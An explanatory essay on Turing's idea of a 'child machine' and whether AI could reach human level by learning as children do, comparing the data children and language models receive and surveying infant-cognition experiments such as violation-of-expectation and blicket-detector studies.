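# Could AI reach human level by learning the way children do? Learning efficiency, hardware and software

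## What does it mean to build an AI that learns like a child?

A child machine is a computer program that starts out with something like the mind of a young child and acquires adult abilities by learning. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950, and a number of cognitive scientists and AI researchers still see it as a route to human-level AI. They point out that a child learns to talk, handle objects and guess what other people want within a few years, while AI companies train their leading models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If researchers found out how children do this, they could perhaps build a machine that learns the same way, and progress would depend less on increasing the size of models and the amount of data. Critics answer that larger models keep getting better anyway, that the comparison ignores the head start evolution gave children,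 or that the study of minds and brains has little to offer engineers.

### Turing's proposal

Turing (1950) asked what a computer would need to do well at the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. He thought the hardware was nearly within reach. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favored the lower estimates and thought most of this capacity was probably used for visual memories. He said he would be surprised if playing the game satisfactorily took more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 megabytes, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was even less worried about speed, because the parts of existing machines that he compared to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

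Turing thought the problem was the software. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the whole program by hand, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to about 10^9 digits, which matches his figure for the storage. He wanted a quicker way to produce the program.

Turing observed that an adult mind is shaped by its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer need write only the initial state, and teaching can supply much of the rest. Turing presumed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.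 He gave no evidence that the brain is like this, and admitted at the start of the discussion that he had no very convincing positive arguments. But the approach reduces the programmer's work only if the newborn brain is fairly simple. If it contains a great deal of mechanism, the child program could be nearly as long as the adult one.

Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation that is likely to fix it.

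Turing considered teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward. Computer scientists now call learning by trial and error from a reward signal "reinforcement learning". Turing taught a simple machine a few things this way, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that rewards and punishments could only be part of an education, because the amount of information they give a pupil can't exceed the number of them. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would suffer a great many blows. So the teacher needs another channel, such as a language for giving orders. Turing left open whether the machine should start out as simple as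 possible or with a complete system of logical inference built in.

*Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building ethical properties into AI as it develops, adopts Turing's view that intelligence results from structured development, but not his advice to imitate children literally.

### The Logic Theorist

The first AI programs nevertheless started from the adult mind. According to *Allen Newell*, Feigenbaum's memoir of one of the field's founders, Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955. The program worked in elementary logic and eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. People usually count the Logic Theorist as the birth of AI.

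It was equally a piece of psychology, since Newell and Simon developed it by thinking about how human mathematicians look for proofs. In *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003), the psychologist George Miller dates the conception of cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others, to 11 September 1956. On that day, a session at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened with Newell and Simon's paper on their "logic machine". The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths calls AI and cognitive science "siblings" in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*.

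By 1972 the AI researcher Roger Schank was hoping for a program that could learn as a child does, without being spoon-fed information. But the method that came to dominate AI grew out of separate work on networks of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People often compare weights to synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The weights start with random values, so the network's output is noise at first.

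Take a language model, a network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The network receives a run of tokens, say "the cat sat on the", and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose it gives 10 per cent to "mat", which is what the text really has. The training software turns this into an error score, the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability: −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. A perfectly confident correct prediction would score zero. A procedure by the name of backpropagation then works out, for every parameter, how much a slight change in it would raise or lower the loss, and the software moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

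new θ = old θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is the parameter, L is the loss, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the model now gives "mat" a probability of 12 per cent, the loss has fallen to about 2.1. The process repeats with each new stretch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general data. Later stages, some of which use reinforcement learning, adapt the model to particular kinds of work.

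A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a computer in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). For each token, a prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and backpropagation takes about four more. Training a small model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 33 hours on a machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Scaling means improving AI by using more parameters, data and computation with broadly the same method.

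Children seem to have high sample efficiency, meaning that they need little data or experience to reach a given level of performance. A sample-efficient learner may still use a lot of computation, for instance by working on a few examples for a very long time. Children's efficiency seems to come from their priors. A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data, whether from evolution, design or earlier learning.

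Good priors are one source of sample efficiency. Griffiths (2017), in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, gives the example of cause and effect. The usual statistical methods assume little about how causes behave and look only for some pattern of dependence between two things, which takes many observations to establish. People expect that if A causes B, B will follow A nearly every time, so a few examples are enough. But a prior also steers a learner away from other kinds of answer, so the learner will be slow to notice cases where the assumption is false.

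### "Scaling up" and "growing up"

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) set out the modern version of Turing's plan in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They propose to reverse-engineer human intelligence by working out what the mind computes in enough detail to program it. They think part of the answer is "start-up software", the abilities that infants have very early. It includes an intuitive physics, by which infants expect objects to persist and stay solid, and an intuitive psychology, by which they treat other people as having goals and beliefs. The other part is how children learn. On their account, children build models of what causes what and use them to explain, imagine and plan, whereas most neural networks of the time learned to recognise patterns.

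Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, one of the paper's four authors, is the best-known advocate of the programme. According to Communications of the ACM, he told an AI conference in 2018 that developmental psychology had shown Turing's comparison of the child's mind to a notebook to be "completely wrong". He said that the child's starting state and ways of learning are both much more sophisticated than Turing supposed. Turing expected the child's mind to be easy to program because there was so little in it. Today's advocates keep his plan but reject that reason, so they need another reason to believe that programmers can build the starting state.

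In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship scheme, Tenenbaum contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up". He says that in the systems companies scale up, intelligence emerges at the end of learning, new situations are easier to handle the more they resemble the training data, and thinking derives from language. He thinks human minds work in almost exactly the opposite way. Babies, he says, are intelligent from the start and use mental models of the physical and social world to cope with new situations. They also do a good deal of thinking before they can talk, which is why they then learn language quickly.

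He is more cautious than this might suggest. In the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Developing Intelligence Mission*, he says that growing a machine like a child "could be our best bet" for general AI, though it may not be the only one. In 2018 he thought that it almost certainly could not be done within ten years, and probably not within twenty, according to MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*. Some of what the group wrote at the time is now out of date. In 2016 Lake and colleagues could still say that machines lagged strikingly in language, and they doubted, without ruling it out, that bigger data sets and more computing power would be enough. Even so, the disagreement continues. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) still calls the hope that superhuman AI could emerge from patterns in language at sufficient scale a bet, and objects that there is far more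 to intelligence than language. Newer projects share the starting point. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), a machine-learning paper, opens with Turing's question about simulating the child's mind and objects that most current systems learn to predict the world without forming theories of how it works.

### The argument in premises

People use the term "human-level AI" in many ways. Here it means a system that can do the intellectual work that ordinary adults can do, or can learn to do, about as reliably as they do it. Excelling in one field is not enough, but the system doesn't need a body or consciousness. The definition also ignores how much data went into building the system. Otherwise, a model that could do everything a person can do might not count because it was trained on too much data, and advocates of the child machine would be right by definition. The finished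 system must still be able to pick up an unfamiliar job as a person would.

With that settled, the case runs as follows. Each step comes with the questions on which it depends.

1. Children reach general competence on little data and little power. How much less data does a child need than an AI model, and how much computing hardware would such a learner need?
2. Current AI systems do not. The comparison of data bears on this too, and so does a more direct trial: what can a neural network learn from one child's experience?
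3. The difference lies in the starting state and the learning method. What do children start with, and how do they learn so much from so little?
4. Researchers can discover both and program them. What happens when they program these abilities into machines, and what designs do they now propose? How complicated is the program that evolution found, and can brain research reveal the learning algorithm?
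5. Therefore human-level AI need not wait for scaling alone. Does learning from less data cost more computation, and has scaling made the argument unnecessary?

The conclusion is compatible with scaling reaching human level first. It also includes no date, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect the discovery to take a century.

A reviewer objected early on to Lake and colleagues' comparison, pointing out that a person comes to a new task after years of related ones, while the network starts from nothing. They agreed that people never start from scratch, and replied that "that is the secret to their success". The reply is fair, but if earlier experience accounts for most of the child's advantage, pretraining might supply the same thing, and researchers would not need to discover a special starting state. Lake and colleagues doubt that training ordinary networks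 on many related tasks would be enough. They say that the form in which a learner represents the world also matters, which experiments will have to test.

The claim that researchers can discover what children have and program it into a machine seems the most open to doubt. *The New Associationism* (2026), an essay on what deep learning can teach us about human learning, grants that current models train on vastly more data than any person meets, but points out that nobody has a well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning. It looks to AI for hints about the mind, which is the reverse of Tenenbaum's approach.

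### Birds and aeroplanes

Sceptics often compare AI to flight. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig remark that people learned to fly only after the Wright brothers and others stopped copying birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. By this reasoning, engineers don't need to study children to build AI.

Griffiths accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. Aerodynamics constrains both birds and jets, so someone can learn it by studying a bird's wing and then use it to build something that looks nothing like a bird. He wants to find the equivalent for thought, the mathematical principles that constrain any intelligent system, whatever it is made of.

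The idea goes back at least to the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry them out (Marr, 1982). He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". The levels constrain each other only loosely. For example, a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, plays noughts and crosses by the same standard method as an electronic one.

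"Learning like a child" can mean two things. One is to copy the brain's cells and the rules by which their connections change. The other is to use whatever means suit a computer to solve the child's problem of getting from sparse experience to a usable understanding of the world. Tenenbaum and Griffiths want the second, as do Lake and colleagues, who advise understanding the mind's "software" before its "hardware".

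Griffiths's reply shows that the same theory explains how birds and aeroplanes fly, but not that watching birds is the quickest way to find that theory. The Wrights' use of a wind tunnel suggests that it may not be. A believer in scaling could say that large training runs play the same role in AI as the wind tunnel did in flight, and that engineers are using them to find the principles of intelligence without studying children. Griffiths concedes that it isn't clear which features of the brain will carry over to machines. He names the neuron as a computing unit, the efficiency of particular mental strategies and the structure of the problems that people solve, and thinks the last is the most likely.

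The choice also affects what we can learn from the brain about how much hardware an AI would need. If the goal is to copy the brain's mechanism, the number of synapses and the rate at which they work give a rough estimate. If the goal is to solve the same problem in another way, the brain proves only that the problem can be solved with about that much hardware, and a computer's own solution might need much more or much less.

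## How much less data does a child need than an AI model?

Children learn to talk from a few tens of millions of words. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates the total for early development at 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that humans are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. But Samuel Knoche argued in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison.

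### Counting words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough upper and lower bounds on how many words people take in. Children in talkative homes hear about 10^6 words a month, or 6 × 10^7 by the age of five and a little over 2 × 10^8 by twenty. A keen reader might double that. Children who grow up around little speech hear perhaps a tenth as much, and without reading they would reach only about 3 × 10^7 words by twenty. Frank points out that they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

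Patel gets the same adult figure by assuming that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 2.1 × 10^8 words.

The amount of text used to train AI models keeps growing. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 5 × 10^11 tokens. The leading open models that Knoche lists trained on 1.5 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^13, and Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. If an adult has encountered 2 × 10^8 tokens, a model trained on 10^13 has had 50,000 times as much text, and one trained on 4 × 10^13 has had 200,000 times as much. Patel's ratio of "close to a million fold" would require about 2 × 10^14 training tokens, which is within his range but well above the figures on Knoche's list.

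These ratios don't quite measure sample efficiency, because the model and the 18-year-old don't reach the same level of performance. The writer Gwern remarks in the 2026 essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model of 2024 knew far more than any one person, though experts could still usually beat the best models in their own fields. A model that had to learn only what a school-leaver knows might need much less text, but nobody knows how much less. Frank adds that researchers tend to test children on simple tasks with plenty of help and models on hard ones. He still expects a gap to remain after fairer testing, because adults pass most of the models' tests despite having encountered far less language.

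### Counting what the eyes take in

A child also learns by looking. The AI researcher Yann LeCun uses this to turn the comparison upside down. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) estimates what a child has seen in the 16,000 hours it spends awake before the age of four:

2 × 10^6 optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

That is 1.15 petabytes. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, gets 20 terabytes, so by this count the child has had nearly 58 times as much data (LeCun rounds this to 50).

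LeCun's figure of 10 bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre is doubtful. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the signals of the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. The average rate for each type of cell was between 6 and 13 bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so LeCun's figure is about eight times too high if human cells are similar. At 10 bits per second, the child's total falls to 144 terabytes, about 7 times LeCun's text corpus. Text corpora have also grown, and the child's total is only 1.8 times the size of one with 4 × 10^13 tokens, or 80 terabytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding a fifth to the first. This reduces the child's total to 86 terabytes, about the same as the larger corpus.

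LeCun now claims much less than he once did. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision.

Even parity may overstate how much data the child receives. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells carry some of the same information. Other measurements vary. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, lists 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of guinea pig cells but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots. *The restless brain*, a paper on spontaneous brain activity, gives a much lower figure of 10^6 bits per second leaving the retina, of which 10^4 reach the input layer of the visual cortex.

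Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count only the information people take in well enough to act on. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and about one bit per character, since English is so predictable, this is 10 bits per second. The rates for memory champions, players of fast video games and people solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded are all within a factor of about two of that. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

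| Rate | Data by age four | Ratio to 20 TB of text | Ratio to 80 TB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes/s per fibre (LeCun) | 1.15 PB | 58 | 14 |
| 10 bits/s per fibre (Koch and colleagues) | 144 TB | 7 | 1.8 |
| The same, less the overlap between the eyes (Knoche) | 86 TB | 4 | 1.1 |
| 10^6 bits/s leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 7 TB | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 10^4 bits/s reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 72 GB | 0.004 | 0.0009 |
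| 10 bits/s for the whole person (Zheng and Meister) | 72 MB | 0.000004 | 0.0000009 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 16 million, mostly because they count different things. The higher ones count the signal that the eye sends, and the lowest counts what a person can use. Text also takes up less space when its predictable parts are left out. Knoche allows about 4 bits per token, which reduces the corpus from 80 terabytes to 20. He then calculates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent about 15 times as much information as the corpus contains. But he has removed the repetition from the text and left most of it in the video, as he partly acknowledges.

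The lowest figure may leave out much of what children learn, because they can learn things without being able to report them. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex reorganised itself to some extent, but even a kitten that learned the new range of angles perfectly would have gained only about 2 bits, because the range had shrunk from 180 degrees to 40 and log2(180/40) is about 2. But the kitten may have needed far more data than that to learn the new range, just as a pollster has to interview a thousand people to estimate a single percentage. So the 10 bits per second may be a fair estimate of what people retain, but it doesn't measure how much experience they need.

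### People who cannot see or hear

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in a comment on Knoche's post that the amount of visual data people receive does not explain their intelligence. He guesses from memory that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data going to the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. Yet he says that people born blind, and deafblind people, are "basically just as smart and competent" as others except where a task needs the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument. Gwern agrees that the fluid intelligence of deaf and blind people is often normal, but says they do much worse at language tasks.

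None of them gives measurements, and evidence from deafblind people is hard to interpret because many have some sight or hearing, or had it when they were very young. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. But the evidence from blindness alone weakens LeCun's argument, because it shows that the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. If Byrnes's 99 per cent is about right, a blind four-year-old has received roughly 1.5 terabytes through the other senses, a fiftieth of the larger text corpus, and goes on to become as intelligent as anyone else.

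Experience of the world may still be important. A blind child handles objects, moves about, hears what happens when things fall, and talks to people who answer. These experiences may teach more per byte than either video or text. The child also has a brain that evolved in animals that could see, so a machine with different priors might still need vision.

Patel goes further and says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That seems doubtful for a deaf child in a signing family, who may see as many signs as a hearing child hears words. Frank's lower bound is better evidence for the same point, because it concerns hearing children who learn from very little language.

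### Driving and StarCraft

LeCun and Patel both point out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Knoche reports that Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, about 300,000 times as far, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, about 17 million times as far.

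The teenager, though, has already spent 16 years learning how things move and what people are likely to do. Patel says that even if all of this counts as training data, it is three or four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours to drive, or 3,700 times as long, so the claim holds for Tesla if most of those miles were useful for training. Waymo's road miles take under 7 million hours, about 75 times as long as the teenager's waking hours, so Waymo reaches Patel's range only if its billions of simulated miles are included. The standards also differ, since a new driver can be fairly bad at driving, while a company that runs driverless cars has to prepare them for very rare events.

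Knoche blames the size of the car's computer. The current Tesla machine has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while a human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same level. Byrnes replied that the teenager's earlier experience isn't enough to explain the difference. He imagines a developer who lets a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gives it 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing program could then drive, because otherwise someone would have done this instead of going to the trouble that Waymo and Tesla have. So in his view, the brain can do something that current algorithms can't, even with equal data.

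Knoche accepted that a few algorithmic ideas are missing. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's example.

The gap is just as large for the strategy game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play. AlphaStar, a program from Google DeepMind, first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each is about 18 years of play. It then practised against versions of itself. Knoche calculates from the number of game steps its computers processed in 44 days that this self-play amounted to 13,300 years, or about 1,100 years for each of its 12 learners. But self-play required only computing time, so AlphaStar's designers had little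 reason to limit the number of games.

Programs designed to learn from little data can do much better. The Atari 100k test allows a program about two hours of play on each of 26 old video games. EfficientZero V2, which practises inside a world model, beat the human score on 15 of them. It scored about 23,000 in Demon Attack, where the human score was 2,000, but only 100 in Private Eye, where the human score was about 70,000. Byrnes objects that such results hide much of the practice. If a chess program needed only 100 real games but simulated another 40 million, he would still want to know about the 40 million. People mostly stop attending to their senses while they rehearse something in their heads, so he thinks their rehearsal replaces new data rather than adding to it. His objection matters for comparing brains with machines, but an engineer who is short of real data would still benefit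 from the simulated games.

### A video game without the usual cues

Rewards are rare in Private Eye, and a player has to work out where to go. People have a good idea of where to look before they start. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this helps by removing familiar cues.

They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, collects a key and takes it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. Then they made versions that looked or handled differently but kept the same structure, rewards and shortest route. They recruited 120 people online for each version, told them nothing about the goal, and let each person play only once.

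| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures mislead, e.g. the monster looks like a coin | 6.1 minutes |
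| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay, and they stopped everyone at 30 minutes. The 20-minute figure may therefore understate the difficulty.

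A reinforcement learning program played a smaller game of the same kind, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its type of neural network, though supposedly a blank learner, has a built-in assumption that similar patterns mean similar things.

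Knoche uses the experiment to argue that human efficiency comes largely from priors. The experiment shows that priors matter, but not that they account for the whole gap. In a simple game that both people and the program played, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the usual pictures and 6,500 when new textures hid what things were. The program needed about 4 million either way, so the new textures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding every cue about objects slowed people down by a factor of 11, which is also far too little to close such a gap. Players still knew a good deal in all these versions, such as that games have goals and that things fall. The researchers made an even harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of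 times.

Priors can also lower a player's score. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected nearly four times as much reward as the people did.

The experiment can't show where the players' knowledge came from. The tendency to notice objects may have evolved, but people have to learn that keys open doors. If players learned most of the useful priors in childhood, a fair comparison has to count the data they learned them from.

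### From birth, within a session, and for one more skill

The word count and LeCun's calculation both cover all the data a learner has received since it started. Knoche's complaint about unfair comparisons is strongest here, because a network starts with random parameters and a baby doesn't. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store anything like a trained network. Whoever is right, the large ratios all compare a whole childhood with a whole pretraining run, so they don't show how quickly a child or a trained model learns something new.

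Within a single session, current models need very few examples. Knoche notes that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from one example, and can use unfamiliar software after reading the instructions once. It works from the text in front of it, without changing its parameters. By this measure there may be little or no gap, although a person will still remember the new notation next week, while the model will need someone to show it again.

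The third quantity is the data that an educated learner needs to gain one more lasting skill, and Patel's case is strongest here. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. He says AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, even polishing Word documents, and then have the model try each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own. Evolution and childhood don't easily explain this gap, because by this stage the model has also been pretrained.

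This evidence shows what companies do, but it isn't a controlled comparison. A company that hires hundreds of experts may want a model that almost never makes a mistake for millions of customers, and it can spread the cost over all of them. It has no reason to find out whether ten experts would have been enough. Knoche makes a similar point about pretraining, where new text has usually been cheaper than getting more out of each page. A proper test would give a trained model and an educated adult the same short course in something new to both and test them a month later. Human-level AI must be able to learn unfamiliar jobs, so the result would matter more than how many words either had seen before.

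## What do children start with, and how do they learn so much from so little?

Adults playing a new video game already know a lot about objects and goals, but testing adults can't show how much of this knowledge evolution supplied. Psychologists therefore study infants, who have had little time to learn. Babies a few months old already seem to expect objects to stay solid and people to reach for things on purpose, and preschoolers can learn a new word or what causes something from a few examples. Psychologists still disagree about whether the early expectations are innate and what kind of inference makes the fast learning possible.

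### Testing infants by where they look

Young infants can't answer questions and are clumsy with their hands, so experimenters measure how long they look at things. In a typical violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant watches one event again and again until it loses interest. The experimenter then shows two new events that look much alike, but only one breaks a rule, such as that solid objects can't pass through each other. If infants look longer on average at the event that breaks the rule, the experimenter concludes that they expected the rule to hold.

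In 1987 the psychologist Renée Baillargeon showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then placed a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it would have hit the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept going until it lay flat where the box should have been. According to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, a paper on how infants search for hidden objects, infants as young as 3.5 months looked longer at the impossible event. At that age, only infants who had quickly lost interest in the swinging screen before the box was added showed the effect. They seemed to remember the hidden box and expect it to stop the screen.

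This was much earlier than studies of reaching had suggested. Infants start to reach for hidden objects at about 8 to 10 months. At nine months, if they have found a toy in one place, they often search there again after watching someone hide it in another. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget took this to mean that their understanding of hidden objects was still fragile. Yet eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves a toy from the wrong hiding place.

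Other experiments tested what infants expect of numbers and agents. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed 32 five-month-olds simple sums acted out with dolls. A screen hid one doll, a hand added another behind it, and the screen dropped. The infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that kept reaching for one of two toys, and then swapped the toys' positions. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same one, as if they had understood the earlier reaches as attempts to get a particular toy. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, a study that showed similar events to adults, lists more such findings, including that infants look longer when objects float in mid-air and when agents take a needlessly roundabout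 route.

The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke explains such results by proposing that infants are born with core knowledge, a set of basic systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. In her account, later learning builds on these systems. The object system, for example, represents things as bodies that hold together, move along unbroken paths and affect each other only by touching.

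### What does a longer look mean?

Critics point out that infants also look longer at things that are new or that move more. In the drawbridge experiment, the impossible event contained more movement than the possible one. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants of five and a half months looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box in the way.

Dunn and Bremner tested for this problem directly in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*. Some six-month-olds saw an object turn into a different one while it was out of sight, and others saw a new object. Looking time increased by about the same amount in both groups, so it didn't distinguish an impossible event from a novel one. But the infants who had seen the impossible change also turned to look at people more often, which suggests that they had noticed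 more than novelty.

Researchers have also measured infants' pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports that pupils responded to violations of expectation involving hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. Looking times may overestimate what younger infants know, or pupils may be a less sensitive measure.

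Small samples are another problem. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill, while a second shape, the helper, pushed it up and a third, the hinderer, pushed it down. When the infants were then offered a choice between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. But when 37 laboratories jointly repeated the experiment, only 49 per cent of the roughly 380 infants who saw the helper and the hinderer chose the helper. The claim that infants judge others by how they behave is therefore now in doubt. The replication did not test whether infants expect people to pursue goals, or any of the findings about objects.

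The evidence on objects is stronger, because many kinds of impossible event produce the effect and novelty doesn't easily explain all of them. But infants can have these expectations without reasoning about them as an adult would. The nine-month-old who looks at the right hiding place but reaches for the wrong one may remember the object well enough to look in the right place, but not well enough to avoid reaching where it reached last time.

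### Four ways of learning

Infants also learn quickly. One thing they have to find out is where words begin and end, since speakers seldom pause between them. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of speech from a synthesiser, which consisted of four invented words such as "pabiku" and "golatu", repeated in random order without pauses or stress. The only clue to the boundaries was how well each syllable predicted the next:

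P(next syllable | current syllable) = number of times the pair occurs ÷ number of times the current syllable occurs

In a stream of four made-up words played to 24 infants, the probability that one syllable would follow another was 1 within a word, because "pa", for example, always came before "bi". At the end of a word it was about 1/3, since any of the other three words could follow. The infants then listened for an average of 6.8 seconds to the words and 7.6 seconds to sequences that straddled a word boundary, such as "tudaro", so they could tell the two apart. They had also heard the words more often than those sequences, but a later experiment by the same group removed that difference and got the same result. Language models learn from this kind of regularity too, so children and current AI may have statistical learning in common.

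Children also infer causes. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues invented the "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. David Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik used it in 2004 to show that four-year-olds take account of how common a cause is. Some children first saw 2 of 12 blocks set off the machine, and others saw 10 of 12. Then two new blocks, A and B, set it off together, and A set it off alone. Since A is enough to explain both results, the children have learned nothing about B and should judge it by how common blickets are. B therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of being a blicket in the first group and a 5 in 6 chance in the second. The children called B a blicket much more often when blickets were common.

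Surprise affects what infants learn about. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that rolled down a ramp and either stopped at a wall or seemed to pass through it. They then taught the infants that the ball made a certain sound. Only the infants who had seen the ball seem to pass through the wall learned this. They didn't learn the sound of a different toy, so the surprise had not simply made them more alert. During free play, infants tended to bang a toy that had seemed to go through a wall and drop one that had seemed to float, apparently to test whether the first was solid and whether the second would fall. An infant who concentrates on events it predicted wrongly may need less data than a learner that attends equally to every event.

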